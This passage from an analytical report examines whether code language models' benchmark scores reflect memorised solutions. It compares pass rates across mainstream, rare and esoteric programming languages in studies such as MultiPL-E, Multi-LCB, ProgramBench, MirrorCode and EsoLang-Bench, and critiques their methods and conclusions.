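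Translators can also drop tasks that are difficult to translate. *A Preliminary Study of Multilingual Code Language Models for Code Generation Task* (Dandamudi and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2024) tested a version of *MultiPL-E* that had 158 HumanEval tasks in Java and 156 in Rust. Suppose a model solves 131 of the 164 Python tasks, or 79.9%. On the 156 tasks that also exist in Rust, its Python score could be anywhere from 78.8% to 84.0%, depending on how many of the missing eight it solved. A comparison between two languages should therefore use only tasks that exist in both.

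Dropping tasks has a larger effect when the code itself needs translating. *CRUXEval-X* (2024) is a multilingual version of CRUXEval, in which the model has to predict what a function does, so the function must exist in every language. *CRUXEval-X* used language models to translate the functions and correct errors in the translations. Before a further round of repairs, only 333 functions worked in all the languages, although 563 worked in at least 16. A benchmark limited to the 333 would be skewed towards functions that are easy for models to translate, and would probably understate the language penalty.

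Different translations of the same benchmark can give different answers. Dandamudi and Rodríguez-Pérez tested PolyCoder, a small open model from 2022, on HumanEval as translated by *MultiPL-E* and on a manual translation called HumanEvalSynthesize. The scores are for its largest version, with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Translation | Python | JavaScript | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MultiPL-E* | 5.56% | 5.16% | 5.63% | 2.30% |
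| HumanEvalSynthesize | 6.10% | 2.44% | 1.22% | 3.05% |

PolyCoder shows no gap between Python and Java with *MultiPL-E*, but loses four-fifths of its Python score with the manual translation. However, the Java scores amount to only about nine solved tasks against two, which is barely more than chance would explain, and the difference for Rust is well within chance. The two benchmarks also ran on different evaluation software, which may explain part of the disagreement. A similar comparison with a stronger model would be much more informative.

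### When translated benchmarks become public

Translated benchmarks are published online, as the originals are. The *MultiPL-E* prompts are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. HumanEval-X is public with its handwritten solutions, and Athiwaratkun and colleagues released MBXP. A model trained after these releases may have seen a HumanEval task together with a Java solution, so memorisation could raise its Java score as much as its Python score and leave little or no gap between them.

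Researchers still build on the old tasks. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) applies *MultiPL-E*'s rules to the same 164 HumanEval problems, now in 25 languages. Rerunning the converter for a language it already covered does not produce a fresh test, because the same rules yield much the same prompts. A language not yet used for the benchmark carries less risk of memorisation, but models are also likely to be weaker in it.

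Zhang and colleagues accept that *RepoZero* will enter training data. Their answer is to keep adding tasks, which takes fairly little work because every step after choosing the projects is automatic. For older benchmarks, researchers can at least record when each translation was published and compare that date with the model's training cutoff, as they would for the original tasks.

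## Pass rates on the same tasks in mainstream languages

Several groups have run identical tasks in many popular languages, mostly to find out how well models write each one. Models learn from large amounts of Python, Java, JavaScript, C++ and a few others, yet the language penalty can be close to zero in one of these languages and remove most of a model's score in another, even on tasks the model cannot have seen. A lower pass rate in Java therefore does not by itself point to the loss of memorised answers.

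### Codex in Python and 18 other languages

In 2022, *MultiPL-E* tested three models on HumanEval and MBPP in Python and 18 other languages, with 200 attempts per task. The best model, a newer version of OpenAI's Codex, solved 45.9% of the HumanEval tasks in Python. It scored 2.3 points higher in JavaScript, and above 40% in C++, Java, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust, Scala and Lua.

OpenAI had not published Codex's training data, which could have included HumanEval's Python solutions. The translated tasks were new, yet Codex did as well in some languages as in Python, or better. The team took this to suggest that any overlap between the training data and the test had a "negligible impact".

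The scores are not enough to support that conclusion. The gap would also be near zero if Codex could translate remembered Python solutions into JavaScript with little loss, which is plausible for short functions in two languages with similar loops and lists. Codex may also have been better at JavaScript than at Python, with remembered solutions raising its Python score to about the same level.

The comparison is also imprecise. The 2.3-point difference had a p-value of 0.43, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the 95% interval for the Python score minus the JavaScript score runs from about −8 to 3 points. If the true gap were 3 points, Codex were otherwise equally good at both languages, and half of the benefit of memorisation carried over to JavaScript, memorisation would have added 6 points to the Python score. The result is still evidence against a large benefit that applies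 only in Python, unless Codex was otherwise much better at JavaScript.

On MBPP, by contrast, Codex solved 60.3% of the tasks in Python and did significantly worse in every other language. Many MBPP exercises were already common in public code, so memorised Python solutions could explain the gap. But the MBPP prompts also lacked the worked examples that most HumanEval prompts contain. The team suspects that the lack of examples explains some of the weaker MBPP results in languages such as Rust, PHP and TypeScript, because Codex's HumanEval scores fell significantly when they removed the examples from those prompts.

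InCoder, a smaller model, showed the opposite pattern. Python was its best language on HumanEval, but on MBPP it did better in TypeScript, JavaScript and PHP. Memorisation of Python solutions cannot easily explain both results unless the models had very different training data.

Small differences in the prompt changed scores by as much as some of the gaps between languages. In Perl, a function's arguments arrive in a single unnamed list, and the translated prompts included a line that named them. Leaving out that line lowered Codex's score by 8 points. A different comment style lowered its PHP score by 3.1 points and raised its score in Racket, a much rarer language, by 1.9. Replacing precise types in TypeScript with the catch-all type `Any` lowered the score by 2.5 points. A gap of two or three points between languages is therefore poor evidence for or against memorisation.

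The language penalty is also hard to predict from other facts about a language. Codex generally did better in popular languages, but Lua, with 0.2% of GitHub activity, was its ninth-best. Its pass rates did not correlate strongly with how well it predicted existing code either. Of the 11 languages compared, it predicted code worst in JavaScript and TypeScript, where it solved the most tasks, although those predictions probably came from an older version of Codex.

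### HumanEval-Java and bug repair

In program repair, the model has to fix a bug in the code it is given. Researchers had long used Defects4J, the collection of real Java bugs that Ramos and colleagues later tested for memorisation. In *Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for Defects4J in two common sources of training data. They found four of the projects behind it in CodeSearchNet and the whole Defects4J repository in Google's BigQuery collection of GitHub code.

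Jiang and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, HumanEval-Java. They translated HumanEval's Python solutions and tests into Java by hand, then put a bug into each solution. In the `count_above` task, for example, a bug might replace `>` with `>=`, so that the function also counts numbers equal to the limit. The 164 bugs range from wrong operators to logic errors that take several lines to fix, but each affects only one continuous stretch of code.

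"Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair" tested ten models with 60 million to 6 billion parameters on HumanEval-Java, two versions of Defects4J, and QuixBugs, which has 40 bugs in well-known algorithms. Without extra training, the best model fixed 72% more bugs than the best specialised repair system. Further training on examples of repairs raised the number of bugs the models fixed by 31% to 1,267%.

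Comparing a model's success rates on Defects4J and HumanEval-Java would not show how much leakage had helped, because the two sets are not equally difficult. Defects4J's bugs come from large projects such as Google's Closure compiler, where a fix can depend on code in other files. HumanEval-Java's bugs are artificial and sit in short, self-contained functions. A model could easily fix a larger share of them even if it had memorised many Defects4J repairs. Restricting Defects4J to the 238 of its 837 bugs that are each confined to one continuous stretch of code makes the sets more alike but does not remove this problem.

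HumanEval-Java was also less new to the models than it seems. Its Java code and inserted bugs were new, as Jiang and colleagues say, but the Python solutions had been public since 2021. Riddell and colleagues later found some of them in the Pile, which was part of the training data for CodeGen, one of the models tested. A model that had memorised the correct Python could use it to find the bugs in the Java code. Testing whether any model did this would require the same bugs in Python, which the benchmark does not include.

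Jiang and colleagues also considered leakage less of a worry for repair than for other tasks, since training data usually contain either the buggy code or the fixed code, but not both. However, models can recall the fixed code without having seen it next to the bug. *Comparative Analysis of Pre-Trained Code Language Models for Automated Program Repair*, by Hemati Moghadam, Lijzenga and Zaytsev, later used HumanEval-Java to compare 20 models. The benchmark has been public since 2023, and it cannot test a model on unseen code if the model's training data include it.

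*Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) compares repairs in the Python and Java parts of the ConDefects bug collection and finds no significant difference overall. CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder produced more correct repairs in Java, while LLaMA and StarCoder produced more in Python. The language a model repairs better therefore seems to vary by model, provided that the bugs in the two parts are equally hard.

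### New tasks in twelve languages

The best measurements of the language penalty come from Multi-LCB, the version of LiveCodeBench in 12 languages. Ivanova and colleagues tested 24 open models on tasks published from February to May 2025 and averaged each pass rate over ten runs. The reported percentages imply 131 tasks. The table shows six of the models, with approximate training cutoffs from the paper.

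| Model | Listed cutoff | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | October 2024 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | August 2025 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | November 2024 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | None given | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
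| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | March 2024 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | August 2023 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 12.4 | 2.6 | 12.2 |

GPT-OSS-120B did almost equally well in Python and Rust, while OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B lost nearly all of its Python score in Rust. The listed dates don't rule out that either model had seen the tasks. August 2025 is the release date of GPT-OSS, so its training data must end earlier, but the paper does not show that the data ends before February. The paper gives no cutoff for Nemotron.

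DeepSeek-Coder-33B's pass rate was 1.3 points higher in Java than in Python, but in Rust it lost 85% of its Python score. Memory of these tasks cannot have caused that loss, because the model's cutoff is well over a year before the first of them. Qwen3-235B-Thinking also lost 26 points in Rust on tasks published after its listed cutoff. Memory is slightly harder to rule out for this model, because its developers released this version in July 2025 and may have used newer data in the last stages of training.

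Memorisation probably doesn't explain most of Nemotron's 62-point gap either. If it explained the whole gap, Nemotron would be able to solve only about 3% of the tasks in Python without having seen them, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model of similar size, solved 27.5%. Ivanova and colleagues note that Nemotron had no explicit training in multiple programming languages, which is a more plausible cause.

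Results over several attempts also suggest that much of the Rust penalty comes from unreliable coding. With ten attempts per task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 87.0% of the tasks in Python and 82.4% in Rust, so its gap shrank from 26 points to less than 5. It could evidently find a method for most of the tasks and write it in Rust, but often failed on a single attempt. Some of the narrowing may be because scores near the ceiling leave less room for a gap. Nemotron, by contrast, solved 84.0% in Python and only 18.3% in Rust even with ten attempts.

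Wrong answers were the most common kind of failure in every language. Compile errors were more common in C++, Java, Rust and Go than comparable errors were in Python, and Java, C# and Go programs crashed more often, probably while reading the input. These errors would lower scores on both seen and unseen tasks.

Some of the gaps probably reflect the test set-up more than skill. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with types added, so a model that can solve a task in one can normally solve it in the other. But the tests ran the two languages on different software, Deno and Node.js, which read input differently, and a mistake in reading input would make an otherwise correct program fail.

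The language versions may also matter. GPT-OSS-120B scored between 66% and 72% in ten of the languages, but only 57.3% in C# and 54.1% in Scala. The paper's appendix lists a Scala compiler from 2016 and, for C#, an old system called Mono. These may reject features that models have learned from newer code. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored above 60% in both languages, so the old versions may have affected models differently, depending on which features each model tends to use.

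Even the Python scores varied between test set-ups. Ivanova and colleagues compared 17 of their Python results with those reported by the models' developers or the LiveCodeBench leaderboard for tasks from the same periods. The results differed by an average of 3.6 points, and all but one of the new scores were lower. The researchers conclude that their conversion added no artificial difficulty. That may be right, since the sampling settings could also have differed, but a published Python score and a new Java score could differ by several points because of the test set-up alone.

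### Older tasks and language-specific contamination

Ivanova and colleagues also looked for memorisation of older tasks by plotting the top ten models' average pass rates by month. They found higher scores on older tasks, with drops around the models' cutoffs. They attribute this to contamination and report evidence in the abstract that contamination differs by programming language.

The evidence for that last claim is weak. The main chart averages all 12 languages together, so it cannot show differences between them. The appendix charts each language separately, but the paper describes the decline there as universal and as a sign of "systematic factors rather than language-specific issues". Besides contamination, the paper also attributes the decline to tasks becoming harder over time.

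Ivanova and colleagues report results by language for all 1,055 tasks and for the 131 new ones. This allows a more direct check, because we can subtract the new tasks to get pass rates on the 924 older ones. The table shows the results, averaged over nine Qwen3 models whose listed cutoff, October 2024, is later than most of the older tasks. The percentages in brackets give each gap as a share of the Python score.

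| Language | Older tasks | New tasks | Gap, older | Gap, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 74.4 | 54.7 | – | – |
| Java | 70.0 | 51.6 | 4.4 (6%) | 3.1 (6%) |
| C++ | 69.5 | 52.4 | 4.9 (7%) | 2.3 (4%) |
| C# | 65.3 | 47.5 | 9.1 (12%) | 7.2 (13%) |
| Ruby | 62.5 | 44.2 | 11.9 (16%) | 10.5 (19%) |
| PHP | 62.4 | 48.1 | 12.0 (16%) | 6.6 (12%) |
| JavaScript | 59.4 | 44.1 | 15.0 (20%) | 10.6 (19%) |
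| TypeScript | 56.9 | 42.0 | 17.5 (23%) | 12.7 (23%) |
| Rust | 52.0 | 38.0 | 22.4 (30%) | 16.7 (30%) |
| Kotlin | 49.2 | 44.1 | 25.2 (34%) | 10.6 (19%) |
| Go | 48.7 | 38.2 | 25.7 (35%) | 16.5 (30%) |
| Scala | 43.4 | 35.1 | 31.0 (42%) | 19.6 (36%) |

Every language's gap with Python is larger on the older tasks, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. As a share of the Python score, the average gap is 22% on older tasks and 19% on new ones, and for most languages it hardly changes. If working in another language lowers the score by a fixed proportion, memorisation explains little of the 5.7-point difference, and attributing all of it to memorisation would overstate the effect.

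Results from DeepSeek-Coder-33B help to decide between these readings, because its August 2023 cutoff also comes before most of the older tasks. Its average gap between Python and the other languages was 6.9 points on older tasks and 4.2 on new ones, or 30% and 25% of its Python score. The gap was therefore wider on older tasks, much as it was for the other models, even though this model could not have memorised most of them. This is probably because the older tasks are easier, so there are more points to lose, as in Lang and colleagues' comparison of Java and Haskell. One weak model is only a rough guide to nine stronger ones, but its results give no reason to attribute the extra 5.7 points to memorisation.

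In the table, Kotlin's gap is more than twice as large on the older tasks as on the new ones, while the gaps for Java and C++ barely change. Python-specific memory should have affected all three, so a fault in the tests seems more likely. One of the nine models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 35.9% in Kotlin on the new tasks but 33.8% on the full set, although it did better on the full set in all the other languages. On tasks from July 2024 to May 2025, which include the new ones, it scored 26.8%. No plausible change in difficulty or memory would make tasks from the second half of 2024 so much harder in Kotlin alone.

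These results don't rule out memorisation of the older tasks, because it could have raised scores in every language by similar amounts.

### Rebuilding whole programs in another language

Short tasks don't show how a change of language affects larger projects, where there is more code to remember. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 tasks. In each, a coding agent gets a working program and its documentation, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The originals are open-source projects, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The agent has no internet access, can run the original but not read its code, and may use any programming language. Hidden tests, typically several hundred per task, then compare the two programs' behaviour.

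None of the nine models fully solved any task. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks, so the comparison between languages relies on partial scores.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues reran the benchmark but banned agents from using the original program's language, so that they could not write out code they remembered. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did noticeably worse under the ban. The three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other four models' scores hardly changed.

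When free to choose, the agents had used the original language in exactly half of the runs. Banning that language required no change in the other half, so any effect on the average score must come from the runs where agents would otherwise have used it. The effect in those runs would be about twice as large as the effect on the average. The effect on each model's score also depends on how often that model would have used the original language, which varies between models.

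The ban also affected how well agents could program, because it pushed them towards Python. None of the original programs was mainly in Python, so Python was always allowed, and its share of the runs rose from 36% to 51%. If the GPT models write better Python than Go or Rust, the switch could have helped them more than any loss of memorised code hurt them. Yang, Lieret and colleagues similarly suggest that models are bad at choosing the language that suits them and the task.

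The drop for the two Claude models is consistent with memorisation, but it may instead reflect having to give up a language in which they worked well. In *E2E-SWE*, some newer Claude models reproduced large parts of public projects, but Opus 4.6 did not do so on any task. A better test would have each agent write in one language, such as Go, and compare its results on projects originally written in Go with its results on equally hard projects originally written in Rust. Both sets would require the same skill in Go, but the agent could recall code word for word only for the projects originally written in Go.

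The agents' programs in the unrestricted runs also differed considerably from the originals. Those that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and a median of 3 files, compared with 15. The agents did not reproduce whole projects unchanged, but they could still have remembered particular functions or algorithms, since a short program can consist largely of code copied from a longer one.

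*MirrorCode*, which the research group Epoch AI built with the AI evaluator METR, sets a similar task but fixes the language in advance. It has 25 programs, among them Unix utilities, interpreters and bioinformatics tools, and supports six languages for the agent's version. The agent can run the original and read its documentation and some example tests, but has no access to its source code or the internet. To solve a task, the agent's program must exactly match the original's output on every test, including the roughly one third that the agent never saw.

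Agents can do some of these tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so even they do not count as solutions under the strict rule, which requires passing every test.

Because the original programs are public, Epoch AI screened them for signs that models had memorised the code. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI infers that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it may have contributed.

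That reading is reasonable, since the first group suggests that models can succeed without detectable memorisation and the second shows that memorisation is not always enough. But these results don't measure how much memorisation helps. The programs that models have memorised best may be the most widely used, which also tend to be large and hard to rebuild. Even if memorisation doubled a model's chance of success on each of these programs, the model could still fail on them more often than on small, obscure ones. Estimating the benefit would require comparing success rates on memorised and unmemorised programs of similar difficulty. The screen may also miss what a model has learned about how a program works if the model cannot reproduce the code.

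The current leaderboard uses 15 of the larger programs, each in both a mainstream language, generally Go, and Ada, which has much less public code. Epoch AI runs each combination three times and allows an agent up to seven days per attempt. Its main score averages the results into one figure per model, so it does not show whether agents did worse in Ada. The difference would be worth reporting, because the same tests apply to both versions. If a program was originally written in Go, an agent might reproduce remembered code for the Go version but would have to translate it for the Ada version. Programs originally written in C or Rust would need translating in both cases, so the gap between Go and Ada on those would estimate how much worse agents do in Ada when the original code is in neither language.

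## Pass rates in rare and invented languages

A model tested in C++ or Java may have memorised a solution in that language. This is unlikely in a language with almost no public code, where a model that has memorised the Python solution still has to translate it. Ada, the second language in *MirrorCode*, is a mild example, and other researchers have chosen far rarer ones. However, the model has been trained on little code of any kind in such a language, which makes the language penalty much larger.

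A large language penalty makes the benefit of memorisation hard to measure. Suppose memorisation adds 10 points to a model's Python score and none of this carries over to the translated benchmark. If the language penalty is 3 points, roughly the figure for Java on Multi-LCB's new tasks, the gap between the two scores is 13 points. An error of a fifth in the penalty then shifts the estimate of memorisation by less than a point. If the penalty is 80 points, the gap is 90, and the same proportional error shifts the estimate by 16 points, more than the 10 points being measured. The translated score would also be close to zero, where the correction for the language penalty no longer works.

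### Five esoteric languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models in five "esoteric" languages, which people invented as jokes or experiments and hardly anyone uses for practical work. Each can express any algorithm that Python can. The last column gives the number of GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name. For comparison, Python has 684,596.

| Language | What a program looks like | Repositories |
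|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change them | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | Commands made of spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid, which execution can cross in four directions | 86 |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, with no variables | 25 |
| Shakespeare | A play whose characters hold numbers and calculate by talking | 11 |

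These counts are only a rough guide to how much code a model has seen, because tagging is optional and a repository tagged "brainfuck" may hold an interpreter written in another language.

This Befunge program prints "Hello World!":

```
"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@
```

The quotation marks put the letters between them on a stack, from which the program always takes the top item. The text is backwards so that the H ends up on top. Execution then goes back and forth between `>` and `_`. On the way right, the colon copies the top letter, `#` skips the comma, and `_` checks the copy. If there is a letter, `_` sends execution left, where the comma prints the letter, `#` skips the colon, and `>` turns it round again. Once the stack is empty, `_` lets execution continue to `@`, which ends the program.

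Some Brainfuck programs are even shorter. The five-character program `,[.,]` reads a character, prints it, and repeats until the input runs out. But adding two integers is laborious, because the numbers arrive as separate characters and each memory cell only holds values up to 255. To add 999 and 1, a program has to store the numbers digit by digit and carry the ones itself.

### Scores in EsoLang-Bench

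Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. The easiest include adding two integers and reversing a string. The hardest include counting the out-of-order pairs in a list and finding who survives when people in a circle are eliminated in turn (the Josephus problem). The wording is new, but these are standard exercises with many public solutions in Python.

Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Each prompt contained the problem and full documentation for the language. They tried five prompting methods. One asked for a single answer, one added three solved examples, and the other three let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing how it had run. A problem counted as solved only if the program passed all six tests.

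GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 79 in each. The paper gives no Python or JavaScript scores for o4-mini. The best result in the esoteric languages, across all models and methods, was 11.2%, or nine problems, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. The best scores in the other esoteric languages were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in any esoteric language.

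The solved examples raised the average score across models and languages only from 1.3% to 1.5%, according to the paper's main table, although the text gives the gain as 0.8 points. The examples were problems from the benchmark, so a model could have gained up to 3.8 points by copying them. The Brainfuck documentation also included a Hello World program, which is the benchmark's first task.

With a single answer per problem, GPT-5.4 scored 100% in Python and 2.5% in Brainfuck. The gap alone cannot show how much is due to the language penalty and how much to memorisation. The *EsoLang-Bench* project page, which describes the first version from March 2026, concludes that code generation "relies on training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". The revised paper, from May, puts more weight on how well models generalise to unfamiliar languages, which fits the evidence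 better.

### Compile errors and logic errors

The kinds of mistake models made give some idea of what caused the gap. Sharma and Chopra sorted GPT-5.4's failures into compile errors (the interpreter rejects the program before running it), runtime errors (the program crashes) and logic errors (the program runs but gives the wrong output). In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of attempts failed to compile. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% failed to compile, and 35% to 60% had logic errors.

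Compile errors are part of the language penalty, because a model that cannot write a valid Unlambda program will fail whether or not it remembers the Python solution. When the model made logic errors, Sharma and Chopra found that it had typically recognised the right kind of algorithm and then mistranslated it, for example by moving one memory cell too far in Brainfuck. Logic errors could in principle come from being unable to use a memorised solution, but a remembered Python solution would mainly have supplied the algorithm, which the model had typically already recognised.

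Sharma and Chopra link the two patterns to rarity, with compile errors dominating in the languages that have the least public code. Their counts don't quite support this, because Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace, yet most of the model's Befunge programs compiled. The percentages also differ between versions of the study. On the project page, 93.4% of the Befunge-98 errors and 59.2% of the Shakespeare errors are runtime errors.

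Some of the Whitespace failures may be due to the test set-up. Sharma and Chopra report that the interpreter rejected programs containing visible characters, although they describe the language as ignoring them. Models often added an English introduction or formatting marks. The spaces and line breaks in these additions count as code, so they would usually have broken the program anyway, but the strict interpreter made a pass impossible.

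### The objection that these languages are simply hard

Brainfuck is hard even for people who know its eight commands, but Sharma and Chopra argue in an appendix that difficulty alone does not explain such low scores. They point out that AI systems had reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on a 56-year-old method for multiplying matrices. They also cite high scores in less common mainstream languages such as Rust, and a study in which accuracy at recognising convex functions fell gradually as the functions became more complex, instead of dropping straight to zero. They infer that scores collapse only when difficulty combines with a lack of training data.

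The mathematical results show that models can solve hard problems in familiar notation, but the models had already solved the same 80 problems in Python. The results do not address the difficulty of writing those solutions in Brainfuck, which its inventor designed to need the smallest possible compiler. The comparison with Rust is more relevant, but Rust is both more common and far easier to write, so it cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. Sharma and Chopra themselves describe the languages as hard by design.

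One of the researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter. This shows that the problems can be solved, but the researchers make no claim about how long a typical programmer would need. They also concede that proving the role of training data would require an invented language of matched complexity and models trained on different amounts of it.

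### The same problems with coding agents

In a June 2026 follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), one of the same models nearly closed the gap. The study tested six coding agents on the 80 problems in four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The agents could edit files, use a command line, and run their programs as often as they liked. They had up to three graded submissions per problem, and after each one they learned only how many of the six hidden tests it had passed.

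| Model and set-up | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, single answer | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4, best prompting method | 6.2% | 11.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4, agent | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, agent | 80.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent | 15.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, agent | 6.3% | 13.8% | 88.8% | 21.3% |
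| Claude Haiku 4.5, agent | 5.0% | 5.0% | 81.3% | 7.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, agent | 5.0% | 6.3% | 31.3% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 failed only one of its 320 attempts. Sharma and colleagues ran each agent three times in each language, and the number of problems solved never varied by more than two between runs.

Whitespace was the only language in which no model had solved any problems, but it was the easiest for the agents. Pass rates in the first study were therefore a poor measure of how hard a language is for a model that can test its work.

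The strongest agents often wrote a Python program, called a generator, to output the Brainfuck or Befunge code they needed instead of writing that code directly. A generator for Brainfuck keeps track of which memory cell holds each value. If the total is in the fourth cell and the program is at the first, an instruction to clear the total outputs `>>>[-]`, meaning "move right three times, then subtract one until the cell is zero". The agent can then work with named values and reusable steps, and correct a mistake in the generator instead of searching through thousands of symbols.

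Opus 4.6 switched from writing Brainfuck by hand to writing a program that generated it when it had to add two integers. Its handwritten program was 1,884 characters long and failed. The generator produced a 24,500-character program that passed every test, and the model reused the generator's code for later problems. The instructions had not suggested this approach.

### Forbidding generators and passing on the strategy

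To see how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues told the two strongest agents to write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. The generators did not have to be in Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust, while Opus 4.6 solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust.

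This version of the test also took away the agents' command line, so they couldn't use it for other tasks, such as running scripts that check a program on many inputs. GPT-5.4's drop of 50 problems may therefore overstate how much generators alone helped. Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with five under the best prompting method in the first study.

Sharma and colleagues report that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare because agents solve those problems without a generator. This conflicts with their appendix, where they say that Whitespace programs have to come from a generator and that Opus 4.6 built one before its first Whitespace task.

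A further experiment tested whether the strategy would help weaker agents. In one group of runs, the agents received written advice, based mainly on Opus 4.6's work, to use a generator, build reusable parts and test them. In another, they also received a small library of Python code that contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
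|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini evidently understood the idea but had trouble building the tools. The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain, because the only code listed for that library is a Befunge simulator, and the agents could already run Befunge programs without limit. Perhaps the simulator was easier to call from their own test scripts.

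### What the closed gap means for memorisation

GPT-5.4 had the same training in both studies, so it had memorised the same Python solutions, if any. Yet the gap between its Python and Brainfuck scores shrank from more than 90 points to about one. The original gap therefore cannot measure how much memorisation raised the model's Python score. Most of the gap came from the difficulty of writing long, fragile programs in an awkward language without being able to test them properly.

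GPT-5.4 may still have memorised some solutions. An agent that remembers how to solve the Josephus problem in Python can use that knowledge when it builds the Brainfuck version, so the tools may have increased the carry-over share. But reciting Python would not have been enough, because the one-line Python answer for adding two integers is little help in writing a 24,500-character program to do the same.

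Copying existing Brainfuck code is also unlikely to explain the results. Sharma and colleagues found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files in a public code collection, a much lower share than the repository tags suggest. For a sample of 20 problems, the overlap with public Brainfuck code was mostly common idioms. The researchers don't claim that the models had never seen the languages.

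Differences between models on this test depend heavily on their ability to build tools. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, gained 48 problems in Brainfuck from a library that contained no answers. The gap between Python and esoteric-language scores would therefore be a misleading way to rank models by how much they rely on memory. Kimi K2.5 solved 98.8% of the problems in Python and averaged 11.3% as an agent in the four esoteric languages, so it would appear to rely on memory almost completely, while GPT-5.4 would appear not to rely on it at all.

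The comparison between the two studies has limits, because many things changed at once:

| | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs | After each attempt, with up to five revisions, in three of the five methods | Without limit |
| Other tools | None | Files and a command line |
| Test information | Inputs and expected outputs, in the methods with revisions | Results only |
| Earlier work | Each problem on its own | Code reusable across all 80 problems |
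| Length limit | 32,000 tokens per answer | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Longest Befunge run | 200,000 steps | 10 million steps |

The use of generators is the only change whose contribution can be determined. The instructions or interpreters may also have changed. One sample solution in the first study is a Shakespeare program containing the line "You are 72.", which the follow-up's instructions list as invalid. Some of the original gap could therefore be E, the loss from faults in the translated tasks.

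Only GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 appear in both studies, but the follow-up lists the model identifier of Kimi K2 Thinking for Kimi, so the two studies may have tested different Kimi models. Sharma and colleagues also did not run the agents in Python. This matters little for GPT-5.4, which had already solved every Python problem without tools.

### Rare languages that are easier to write

A memorisation test needs a rare language, but not one that is awkward to program in. Some languages have little public code but work much like popular ones. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four rare languages: Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. Pyth is a very terse relative of Python. Solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, far more than examples did in *EsoLang-Bench*. Sharma and Chopra suggest that the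 models could use their knowledge of Python once they had seen from the examples how Pyth differs from it.

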